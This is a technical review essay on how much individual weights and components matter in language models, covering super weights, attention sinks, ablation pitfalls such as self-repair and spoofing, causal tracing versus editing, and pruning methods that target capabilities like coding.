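Subramanian and colleagues conclude that some language models don't collapse when their super weights are removed. But they searched for those weights by size and report no activation search for the five unharmed models, so they may not have removed those models' super weights. A search by size would probably have missed the super weight in Llama-7B, which isn't among that model's very largest weights. The experiment does show that size is a poor way to find super weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, larger than the 0.83 of OLMo-1B, yet Qwen2.5-1.5B works just as well without them. It is still unknown whether removing some other weight from Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it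 would make either model collapse.

Some related models depend heavily on a few neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. Guessing uniformly among all possible tokens would give a perplexity of at most a few hundred thousand, so the damaged model assigns the correct tokens far less probability than uniform guessing would. Masking three neurons in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 raised perplexity from 35 to about 5,600. But masking a neuron disables every weight attached to it, and the replication used different models, so these results don't settle whether a model can depend on a single weight.

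A search by activation fails differently, by flagging harmless weights. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, applied it to mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each feed-forward part consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Every model tested had extreme activations that pointed to candidate weights, but zeroing those weights left all the models except Qwen3-MoE able to write coherent text. Qwen3-MoE's super weights lie in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical. Wesel suspects that most of these models lack super weights because their training spreads tokens evenly among the experts, but didn't test this.

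Some of Wesel's spikes appeared with one demonstration prompt but vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts. Using more prompts removes these chance spikes but doesn't show which weights the model depends on. When Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in every passage. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so there is no evidence that the model depends on at least seven of the nine.

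The activation search can presumably also miss weights whose removal breaks the model, because it covers only down projections and detects only extreme values at both input and output. It could not have found the normalisation parameters in BERT.

### A fatal channel in a diffusion model

Most language models generate one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with masked text and fills it in over several rounds. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compared one such model, LLaDA-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B, which has nearly the same architecture.

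In LLaDA, activation channel 3848 is up to five times as large as the next largest outlier, and it stays that large for every token through roughly the first half of the layers. Removing it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 83% to 0%, and the model answered a question about buying glasses by repeating the word "buy". Removing the channel with the highest activations in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy only from 83% to 79%. Both results come from a small subset of the test, but the difference between them is too large to be chance.

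The researchers interpret this as a difference between the two kinds of model. Yet zeroing three weights destroyed Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama-3.1-8B model they tested. The largest channel in Llama-3.1-8B also changes from layer to layer, so deleting one channel may miss the important one. The result shows that Llama-3.1-8B can do without channel 291. Zeroing the weights at the same three coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B as in Llama-3-8B would be a better test for a comparable weakness.

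A model that depends on a single outlier weight isn't necessarily fragile in other ways. Storing each weight of LLaDA in 3 bits lowered its GSM8K accuracy by 1.8%, while the same compression lowered Llama's by 64.7%.

LLaDA is also a counterexample to pruning by the tail exponent $\alpha$. Its early layers have a very low $\alpha$, so the AlphaPruning rule would delete fewer weights there. But when Conzelmann and colleagues deleted half of all the weights, the model scored 8.4% higher if they took more from the early layers than if they took more from the late ones. They explain that the early layers are largely redundant apart from the outlier, which their pruning method protects. At 70% deletion the result reversed on question answering, possibly because the method then had to delete weights connected to the outlier.

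### What the outliers do

The most detailed account of these outliers in left-to-right language models involves attention. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced how large weights produce extreme activations in LLaMA2-7B. Large weights in the gate and up projections of the second block produce an extreme hidden activation for certain tokens, mainly the first token and punctuation. A large weight in the down projection amplifies it, and the result dominates coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream. Yu and colleagues, using their own search, located this model's super weight in the same block, at output 2533.

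The extreme coordinates then give these tokens keys that match most queries, so other tokens direct a large share of their attention to them. This pattern is called an attention sink. Across 100 texts, about 95% of the extreme activations fell on tokens that were also attention outliers. But these tokens have small value vectors, so they contribute little content to the tokens that attend to them.

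This arrangement lets an attention head do almost nothing. A head can't ignore every token, because its attention weights add up to one. If the sink receives a share $a$ and its value is close to zero, the output is

$$a\,v_{\text{sink}} + (1-a)\,\bar v \;\approx\; (1-a)\,\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average over the other tokens. Suppose three ordinary tokens have a score of 1 each. If the sink also has a score of 1, the ordinary tokens keep 75% of the attention. If the sink has a score of 5, they keep 5%, and the output is about one-fourteenth as large. The score depends on the query, so the head can adjust its strength for each token.

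To test this explanation, An and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Adding a learned vector to the attention output didn't prevent outliers, whether the vector was fixed or its strength depended on the context. Two versions developed no outliers. In one, every head had an artificial token with a learned key and value, which could serve as a sink. In the other, the model could multiply the attention output directly by a number that depended on the context. Models apparently don't develop the outliers when they have another way to scale their attention.

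The version with direct scaling had a perplexity of 26.95, slightly better than ordinary GPT-2's 27.24. After the researchers deleted the smaller half of each model's weights, perplexity was 39.5 for the version with direct scaling and 7,236 for ordinary GPT-2. A language model can therefore work well without these outliers, even though models that have them may collapse when they are removed. The evidence comes from models with about 124 million parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

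Other researchers describe the extreme activations as fixed biases, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that their size is stable across inputs. The two descriptions are compatible because the activation can be nearly constant while the attention it attracts varies with the query.

It is less clear how closely the activations and the sinks depend on each other. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed what the first feed-forward block of LLaMA3-8B adds to the start token, and the attention sink disappeared throughout the model. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which weakening the gradients through the value matrices during training suppressed the extreme activations and left the sinks in place. One possible explanation is that a finished model needs the activation to maintain its sink, while a model trained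 differently finds another way to form one. The 2026 paper also attributes outliers at fixed coordinates to the optimizer, whereas An and colleagues attribute them to softmax.

An outlier activation can also correspond to a strong singular direction. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, approximate parts of the network by a single matrix and find that a token's vector becomes extremely long when it lines up with that matrix's leading input-side singular vector. This result applies to an approximate matrix that combines several steps, not to any one stored weight matrix.

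If super weights mainly regulate attention, removing them would impair almost every task, so the resulting collapse is little evidence of where the model stores any particular ability. A search for the parameters behind one capability has to exclude weights like these that almost all tasks depend on.

### Does size track usefulness at all?

Super weights are rare, so they don't tell us how size and usefulness are related for ordinary weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) studies this relationship in a transformer with one block and 2.9 million parameters. The model is simple enough to rewrite as direct connections between tokens, positions, internal features and outputs. The strength of each connection, called a virtual weight, is a product of several of the model's matrices.

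The model has about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times as many as it has parameters, so training can't set them independently. All the connections pass through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide, so the directions for the vocabulary's 4,096 tokens can't all be perpendicular. Strengthening one useful connection therefore also changes others, and some of these side effects are large. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight *interference* if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

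They score each virtual weight in two ways. **Effectiveness** estimates how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed. For a connection of strength $w$ from a source directly to output token $j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the activity of the source (1 if an input token is present, 0 if not) and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. **Helpfulness** is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed:

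$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf 1_{j\ \text{correct}}\big].$$

The last term counts only when $j$ is the actual next token. The weight helps if the value is positive and hurts if it is negative.

Their main example is the input token "IN". In ACETYLCHOLINE, the correct continuation after "IN" is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The last term of the formula is then always zero, and the logarithm is negative for any positive $w$, so this weight can only do harm. Invented numbers show how a large weight can still matter less than a small one:

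| Connection | $w$ | $p_j$ | How often $j$ is correct | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, to an implausible token | 3 | 0.1% | never | 0.0045 | −0.00095 |
| Small, to a plausible token | 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.080 | +0.065 |

The values are averages over the places where the source token occurs. The smaller weight is about 18 times as effective because the output token it promotes already has a high probability in the model. In the trained model, the "utions" connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked these connections by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top places and "E" came second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

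Helpful and harmful virtual weights occur at every size. In a random sample of 7,765, about 48% had positive average helpfulness, though many of these values were too small to distinguish from zero. Some large weights are very helpful. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest virtual weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Effectiveness is a better guide to helpfulness than size. Some moderately effective weights are harmful, but the most effective weights are all helpful, and the top ones are at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight.

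The same pattern holds across the whole model when virtual weights are deleted in order of effectiveness. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.0107 nats (about 1% in perplexity), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats (about 7%). Deleting the same share by size raised the loss far more at every level tested.

The helpful effects are also concentrated. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness in their sample, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they could be wrong for removing many at once. Even 2.4% is about 8 million virtual weights, more than the model has parameters.

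These findings don't directly show which stored weights to delete from a larger model, because a virtual weight combines many parameters, and changing any of them also changes other virtual weights. Turner and colleagues also needed about 537 million tokens of text to estimate effectiveness for this tiny model, and they say that neither score scales well to the largest models.

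## What an ablation result proves

If ablating a part makes a network worse, the network needs that part on inputs like those tested, as long as the rest of the network stays the same. This does not show that the part computes the behaviour that failed. Deleting most of the singular values from two layers of random weights ruined the image classifier described earlier, although those layers had learned nothing. An ablation that does no damage does not show that the part is idle either, because another part may compensate for its loss.

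A part is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when we keep that part and ablate everything else. Ablating one part at a time tests only whether each part is necessary.

### Redundant parts

Suppose that two parts of a network, $a$ and $b$, each output 1 for French text and 0 for any other text, and that the network's answer is $\max(a, b)$. If we set only one part to zero, the answer for a French text is still 1 because the other part still outputs 1. The answer changes to 0 only if we set both to zero. Testing one part at a time would therefore give both parts an importance of zero, even though the network has no other way to recognise French.

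Testing every pair would reveal this backup, but not one with three copies. Each of $n$ parts can be either present or ablated, which gives $2^n$ combinations. Without further assumptions we can't skip any of them, because the results for the others don't determine the missing one. Even if the model fails with some parts ablated, it may succeed when one more is ablated, since that might remove something that was suppressing the answer. The 32 blocks of Llama 3 8B give about 4.3 billion combinations. Its 224 weight matrices give about $2.7 \times 10^{67}$, though only 24,976 pairs.

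One common shortcut is the Shapley value, which averages a part's effect over all combinations of other parts that could be present. Researchers usually estimate this average from a sample of combinations. As Li and Janson note, it works with any method of ablation. In the French example, $a$ and $b$ each get a Shapley value of ½, which is more informative than zero. But they would also get ½ each if the answer were $\min(a, b)$, where losing either part reduces the answer to 0. The Shapley value therefore doesn't show whether the other part is a backup or is also required.

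### Self-repair

In the French example, $b$ does the same thing whether or not $a$ is present. In a language model, later parts can also change their behaviour after an ablation and make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

To measure how later parts of a model respond to an ablation, we separate two effects of the ablated part on the next token. The model gives every possible token a score, or logit, which softmax turns into a probability. A part's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to a token's logit, with all other parts held fixed. Its *total effect* is how much the logit changes when we ablate the part and let everything after it respond. If later parts didn't respond, the two effects would have the same size.

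McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct and total effects of ablating layers in a Chinchilla-family language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or feed-forward layer at a time, replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts. In most layers, and for most prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect.

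When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, a layer that adds 2 to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds against any other token by 7.4. After 70% repair, ablating that layer would lower the logit by only 0.6, which would suggest that the layer had multiplied the odds by only 1.8.

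Chinchilla can't have learned such backups from dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it was trained without it. Dropout was an earlier explanation for why models learn these backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and after smaller ablations. They replaced the output of single attention heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens, and defined

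$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads showed some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens there was almost none, and for others the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. We therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming a fixed percentage of repair.

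Part of the effect comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation scales up what remains. If $r$ is the old size divided by the new one,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = (r-1)\,\text{logit} + r\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $r$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation restores more than half of what this logit lost. But it also scales up the logits of wrong tokens. A rival token with a logit of 14, to which the head contributed nothing, rises to 14.28. The correct token's lead therefore falls from 1 to 0.51, when without the rescaling it would have fallen to 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct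 effect. This figure is rough, and normalisation may restore less of the model's actual preference between tokens.

Some feed-forward neurons cause another form of self-repair by partly cancelling an earlier part's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. The ablation result isn't misleading here, because 0.3 is the head's net contribution. The head's direct effect of 1 overstates its importance. A backup, by contrast, starts doing the removed part's job. A small total effect can therefore mean either that a part contributes little or that something has replaced it.

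This kind of cancellation is common in more recent models, even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

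Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added a vector pointing in the same direction as the missing one, especially early in the network. That looks like self-repair, but cosine similarity doesn't measure how much of the missing contribution returned. They also warn that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this response may have a different cause from the ordinary corrections. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, which doesn't show the ordinary corrections, so self-repair doesn't depend on those corrections.

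### What replaces the missing part

Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Suppose a part outputs 10 for every input and a later part subtracts 10 from it. The first part carries no information about the input, and the result is always zero. If we set the first part's output to zero, the result becomes −10, a value that never occurred during training, and whatever depends on it may fail. Replacing the output with its average, 10, would do no damage.

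Li and Janson call the loss of information *deletion* and the harm from a misleading replacement *spoofing*. They try to reduce spoofing with *optimal ablation*, which replaces the part's output with whichever constant gives the lowest average loss. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss. A random replacement, for example, averages the losses from many constants, so its average loss can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

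They compared six kinds of ablation on a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. The table gives the damage for the median attention head or feed-forward block, relative to the damage from optimal ablation. I converted these figures from the ratios they report.

| What replaces the part's output | Damage relative to optimal ablation |
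|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 |
| Its value on another prompt (resampling) | 5.6 |
| Its average over prompts with other names | 3.2 |
| Its average over the task's prompts | 3.0 |
| Its value on the same prompt with other names | 1.1 |
| The best constant (optimal ablation) | 1.0 |

By Li and Janson's definition, about 89% of the damage from zeroing the median part was therefore spoofing. The choice of method also changes which parts look most important. When they ranked the parts by the damage from changing only the names, that ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from zeroing and 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation.

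Changing only the names in the prompt makes the replacement fit well with what the other parts compute. But the replacement still carries some information about the original prompt, and someone has to design suitable substitutions for every new task.

Optimal ablation can mislead too, because it misses parts whose output never changes in the test data. If we test a French detector only on French text, its output is always "French", and the best constant to replace it with is also "French". The measured damage is zero, although the model may need the detector to tell French from English. Zeroing the output would show damage, because the model needs that output even when it never changes. The right method depends on whether we want to know what information a part provides or what happens if it stops working.

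Setting a singular value to zero is a form of zero ablation, so the damage in the spectral experiments may include spoofing. We could test this by keeping the direction's average contribution. After deleting direction $i$, add the constant vector

$$s_i\,\mathbb{E}_x[v_i \cdot x]\;u_i$$

to the layer's output. If the damage disappears, the model needed a fixed offset rather than what the direction conveyed about each input. This would be a useful control for super weights too, because the extreme activations they produce are nearly constant.

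Tests of sufficiency also depend on the replacement values. For the task with names, researchers had worked out by hand a *circuit*, a small set of connections that was supposed to be enough for the behaviour. Li and Janson kept this circuit and ablated all other connections. With average, resampled or changed-name values, an automatic search found smaller circuits with about 84% lower loss than the handmade one, which suggests that the handmade circuit was poor. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss.

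### Removing transistors from a known chip

We rarely know what a part of a trained network does, so it is hard to check conclusions drawn from ablating it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, which has 3,510 transistors, disabled one transistor at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

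Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 had no effect. If the counts cover the whole chip, disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition and none is specific to a game. Disabling a transistor may stop only one game because that game uses an operation while starting up that the others don't.

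Another game might still need the 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect. The test also checked just whether each game started, so it couldn't detect a fault that appears only later in play.

Jonas and Kording suggest a better experiment, in which the processor repeats a single mathematical operation at every step. Disabling transistors would then better identify the ones that carry out that operation. The original ablations were precise, but each game combined too many functions.

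Engineers designed a chip's parts for particular jobs, and the chip doesn't reorganise itself when one fails. Ablation should therefore be easier to interpret in a chip than in a trained neural network, where self-repair adds another complication.

### Finding a fact and editing it

We can also test a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the model, since we might expect the layer that stores a fact to be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this expectation in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completes correctly.

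To locate a fact they used causal tracing, which works by restoration:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls from 92.3% to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers.
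4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

They then tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing different layers with ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to a layer's down projection. They scored each edit by how close it brought the probability of the false answer to 100%.

Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13.

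Some of this could be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to predict. But the result also held where scores had more room to vary. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned one layer to erase a fact, the choice of layer explained 64.3% of the variation, and tracing added only 0.3 percentage points. Across five editing problems and four methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

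They also located facts by ablation, setting feed-forward outputs to zero and measuring the drop in probability. The size of the drop didn't predict where ROME would work either.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. If so, tracing may still correctly show where the model carries a fact, but changing the fact is a separate problem. Being able to change a behaviour by editing one place is then weak evidence that the behaviour was located there. Anyone who wants to remove a dangerous ability also can't assume that the layer where ablation does the most damage is the best one to edit.

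### How far better experiments help

Ablation is still useful despite these problems, because self-repair is usually incomplete and parts vary enormously in importance. If self-repair reduces a part's measured effect by 70%, from 10 to 3, the part still stands out from one with an effect of 0.1. Rushing and Nanda therefore expect ablation to find most of the important parts of a circuit, though it may misclassify borderline cases and miss a part that the model compensates for completely.

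**Joint ablations** can reveal backups. For two parts, compare the damage from ablating both with the sum of the separate damages:

$$I(a,b) - I(a) - I(b).$$

For $\max(a,b)$ in the French example, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the parts can replace each other. For $\min(a,b)$, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so neither works without the other. For parts whose effects add up, it is zero.

Self-repair can help us choose which pairs to test. We can ablate one part, look for later parts whose direct effects grow, and then ablate those as well. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, removing an attention layer left most other attention layers almost unchanged, so the list of candidates may be short. Larger joint ablations push the network further from normal operation and need matched controls.

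**Restoration** starts from a network that has already failed and puts one part's original output back. It complements deletion, as the two toy networks show on a French text:

| Answer | Delete $a$ | Delete both | Delete both, then restore $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | survives | fails | returns |
| $\min(a,b)$ | fails | fails | still fails |

Testing only by deletion misses $a$ in the first network, and testing only by restoration misses it in the second. If restoring a part's output brings the behaviour back, that output is enough *given everything else that still works*, but the part may not be enough on its own.

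The result again depends on how we damage the network first. Li and Janson traced facts in GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small, both with random noise and with an optimal constant in place of the subject. The facts looked more spread out across layers with noise. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the probability of the correct answer with noise, and at most 42.6% with the constant, for layers 30 to 34. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

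**Double dissociation** is a test for whether two parts serve different tasks. If ablating part A harms maths but not general knowledge, maths may simply be more fragile, because one mistake can ruin a long calculation. But if ablating part B harms general knowledge and not maths, a difference in fragility can't explain both results, so the two tasks must depend on at least partly different parts of the network.

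But each half of a double dissociation relies on one task being undamaged by an ablation, which redundancy can also explain. Part A might serve both tasks but have a backup only for general knowledge. The result also applies only to the model as trained. The two outlier coordinates in fine-tuned BERT came close to a double dissociation, yet BERT could learn both tasks without them.

Even a clean double dissociation doesn't identify what a part computes. In the microprocessor, disabling some transistors stopped only one game. If disabling one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling another stopped only Space Invaders, the result would be a perfect double dissociation, although neither transistor performs a function specific to a game. To learn what they do, we would need to compare two programs that differ in a single operation.

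## Finding the parameters behind one particular capability

To find the parameters behind one capability, we have to compare inputs that use it with inputs that don't. We can't get this comparison from a weight spectrum, because we compute the spectrum without any inputs.

Suppose a layer has the weight matrix diag(3, 1). In one network, the earlier layers turn program code into the vector (1, 0) and French text into (0, 1). In another network, they do the reverse. The layer has the same spectrum in both networks, but its largest singular value scales the code vector in the first and the French vector in the second.

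### Scoring parameters on two datasets

Researchers usually score each parameter's importance twice, once on data that requires the capability and once on general data, and then remove the parameters with the highest ratio of the first score to the second. They estimate the scores because measuring each one by ablation would take too long.

One estimate multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input:

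$$A_{ij}(D) = |W_{ij}|\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}[x_j^2]}.$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $x_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies. The score says how much the weight typically adds to the layer's output, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. A gradient-based score takes that into account:

$$G_{ij}(D) = \Big|\,W_{ij}\;\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\Big]\Big|.$$

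Deleting a weight changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so $G_{ij}$ estimates the resulting change in loss, assuming the loss keeps changing at its current rate as the weight goes to zero.

Three invented weights show how the scores work, with code as the target:

| Weight | Size | Typical input (code / other text) | Size × input | Ratio | Size × gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 1 |
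| B | 0.5 | 4 / 0.2 | 2 / 0.1 | 20 | 0.03 / 0.001 | 30 |
| C | 1 | 3 / 0.3 | 3 / 0.3 | 10 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 1 |

Weight A is the largest, but it matters equally for all text, as a super weight would. Weight B is the smallest, but it is the best candidate for a weight behind coding ability. Weight C gets conflicting scores because it carries a strong signal on code, but that signal has little effect on the later layers.

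In both ratios, the size of the weight cancels. The activation ratio for B is just 4 / 0.2, and every other weight that reads the same input has the same ratio. An outlier weight therefore gets no advantage from its size. Outliers may help us find parameters that matter for something, but these ratios have to find the ones specific to code without them. (Subtracting one score from the other would keep the size.)

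### Removing neurons used for code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used such a ratio to remove coding ability from language models, a method they call selective pruning. They removed whole neurons, meaning single numbers inside the feed-forward or attention part together with all the weights attached to them. Their main score for a neuron with activation $z$ was

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}|z|}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}|z| + \epsilon}.$$

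The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps a nearly inactive neuron from getting a huge ratio. The procedure removed the top 2% of feed-forward neurons by score, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until none were left. Recomputing catches backup neurons that become active after the first removals, and it worked slightly better than removing everything in one step.

The general text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection, excluding text labelled as coming from GitHub. In the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, cutting next-token accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by 20%. When accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by only about 35%.

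By the time enough neurons had been removed to raise perplexity on code 64-fold (a rise in loss of 4.2 nats per token), perplexity on general text had doubled (0.7 nats per token). The removed neurons clearly mattered more for code, but removing them also seriously damaged the model's performance on general text.

How well two abilities separate depends on the abilities and the model. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Abilities separated less well in Pythia than in OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa. Pythia was the only one of the four trained without dropout, so this result surprised Pochinkov and Schoots, who had expected dropout to create redundancy and make separation harder. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that dropout caused the difference.

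Targeting a narrower behavior did much less harm to general performance. Removing 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from Llama 2 7B lowered the share of toxic comments it generated from 1.5% to zero. Perplexity rose only from 7.90 to 7.94, and MMLU accuracy fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. But the original rate of toxic comments was already low, and the pruned model might still produce them in response to other prompts.

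Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted like code. They also didn't test whether retraining would restore what pruning removed.

### Weight-adjusted gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, use the gradient-based score but keep its sign:

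$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is any single parameter. If we change each parameter by a small fraction $\epsilon_i$ of its value, the loss changes by about $-\sum_i \epsilon_i\,\mathrm{WAG}_i$. Deleting a parameter means setting $\epsilon_i = -1$, so we predict that deleting one with a score of 0.03 will raise the loss by 0.03, and that deleting one with a negative score will lower it.

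Researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B on coding, maths or commonsense tasks and scored the weights of the attention and feed-forward matrices on data for the same task. Then they zeroed the weights with the highest, lowest or largest absolute scores. On most of the tests, Llama's accuracy fell to nearly zero after they zeroed about 1,500 weights, or one in two million. The other models also collapsed, or began to, by the time about two weights per million had been zeroed.

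Deleting the same number of weights by size alone, or by gradient alone, did no consistent damage. In one example, Qwen had to work out how much money Greg and his three siblings each got. Deleting 8,000 weights by absolute score made it repeat "Greg" over and over, but all six versions with weights deleted by size or gradient solved the problem. This agrees with the failed searches for super weights described earlier, where deleting a model's largest weights changed nothing.

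But these weights are probably not specific to maths or coding. The score uses only data from the target task, so it also selects weights that every task needs. A model that repeats one word has lost general language ability as well as arithmetic. For every task, most of the selected weights were in the last layers. A better test would delete the weights selected on maths and measure how much coding performance drops.

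By the formula, deleting the weights with the most negative scores should lower the loss, but deleting them made the models collapse too. The formula holds only for small changes, and deletion changes a weight by 100%. Weight-adjusted gradients therefore find weights that the model is sensitive to, but they don't reliably predict the effect of removing them.

Datta and colleagues also used the score to choose which layers to update when making a model forget facts from TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. Updating only the 75% of layers with the highest absolute scores, instead of every layer, raised the main forgetting measure in Gemma from 0.289 to 0.360. The model's general usefulness also rose, from 0.532 to 0.589, though that difference is within measurement uncertainty. Without a comparison against a random 75% of layers, we can't tell whether choosing layers by score helped or updating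 fewer layers was enough.

### Why singular directions need not match mechanisms

We could also score singular directions on two datasets. This would locate a capability only if each direction belonged to one mechanism (a map from one kind of input to one kind of output), and directions often don't.

Suppose a matrix contains two maps of strength 1. One responds to code, which arrives along the unit vector $a$, and writes to the first output. The other responds to French, which arrives along $b$, and writes to the second output. The outputs are perpendicular, but the inputs are only 60 degrees apart:

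$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}a^T + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}b^T = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.87\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$ and $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, although the two maps are equally strong. The input-side singular vectors point along $a+b$ and $a-b$, so each mixes the two maps equally.

| What we delete | Output for code | Output for French |
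|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| The larger singular value | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) |
| The smaller singular value | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| The code map itself | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

Deleting the larger singular value cuts each map's response to its own input by three quarters. Deleting the smaller one leaves both responses strong, but the layer no longer distinguishes code from French. Only deleting the code map removes the code response and leaves the French response at full strength.

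Singular directions are guaranteed to match the maps only if the maps have perpendicular inputs, perpendicular outputs and different strengths. If two maps are equally strong, their singular values are equal, and we can rotate the pair of singular directions by any angle without changing the matrix.

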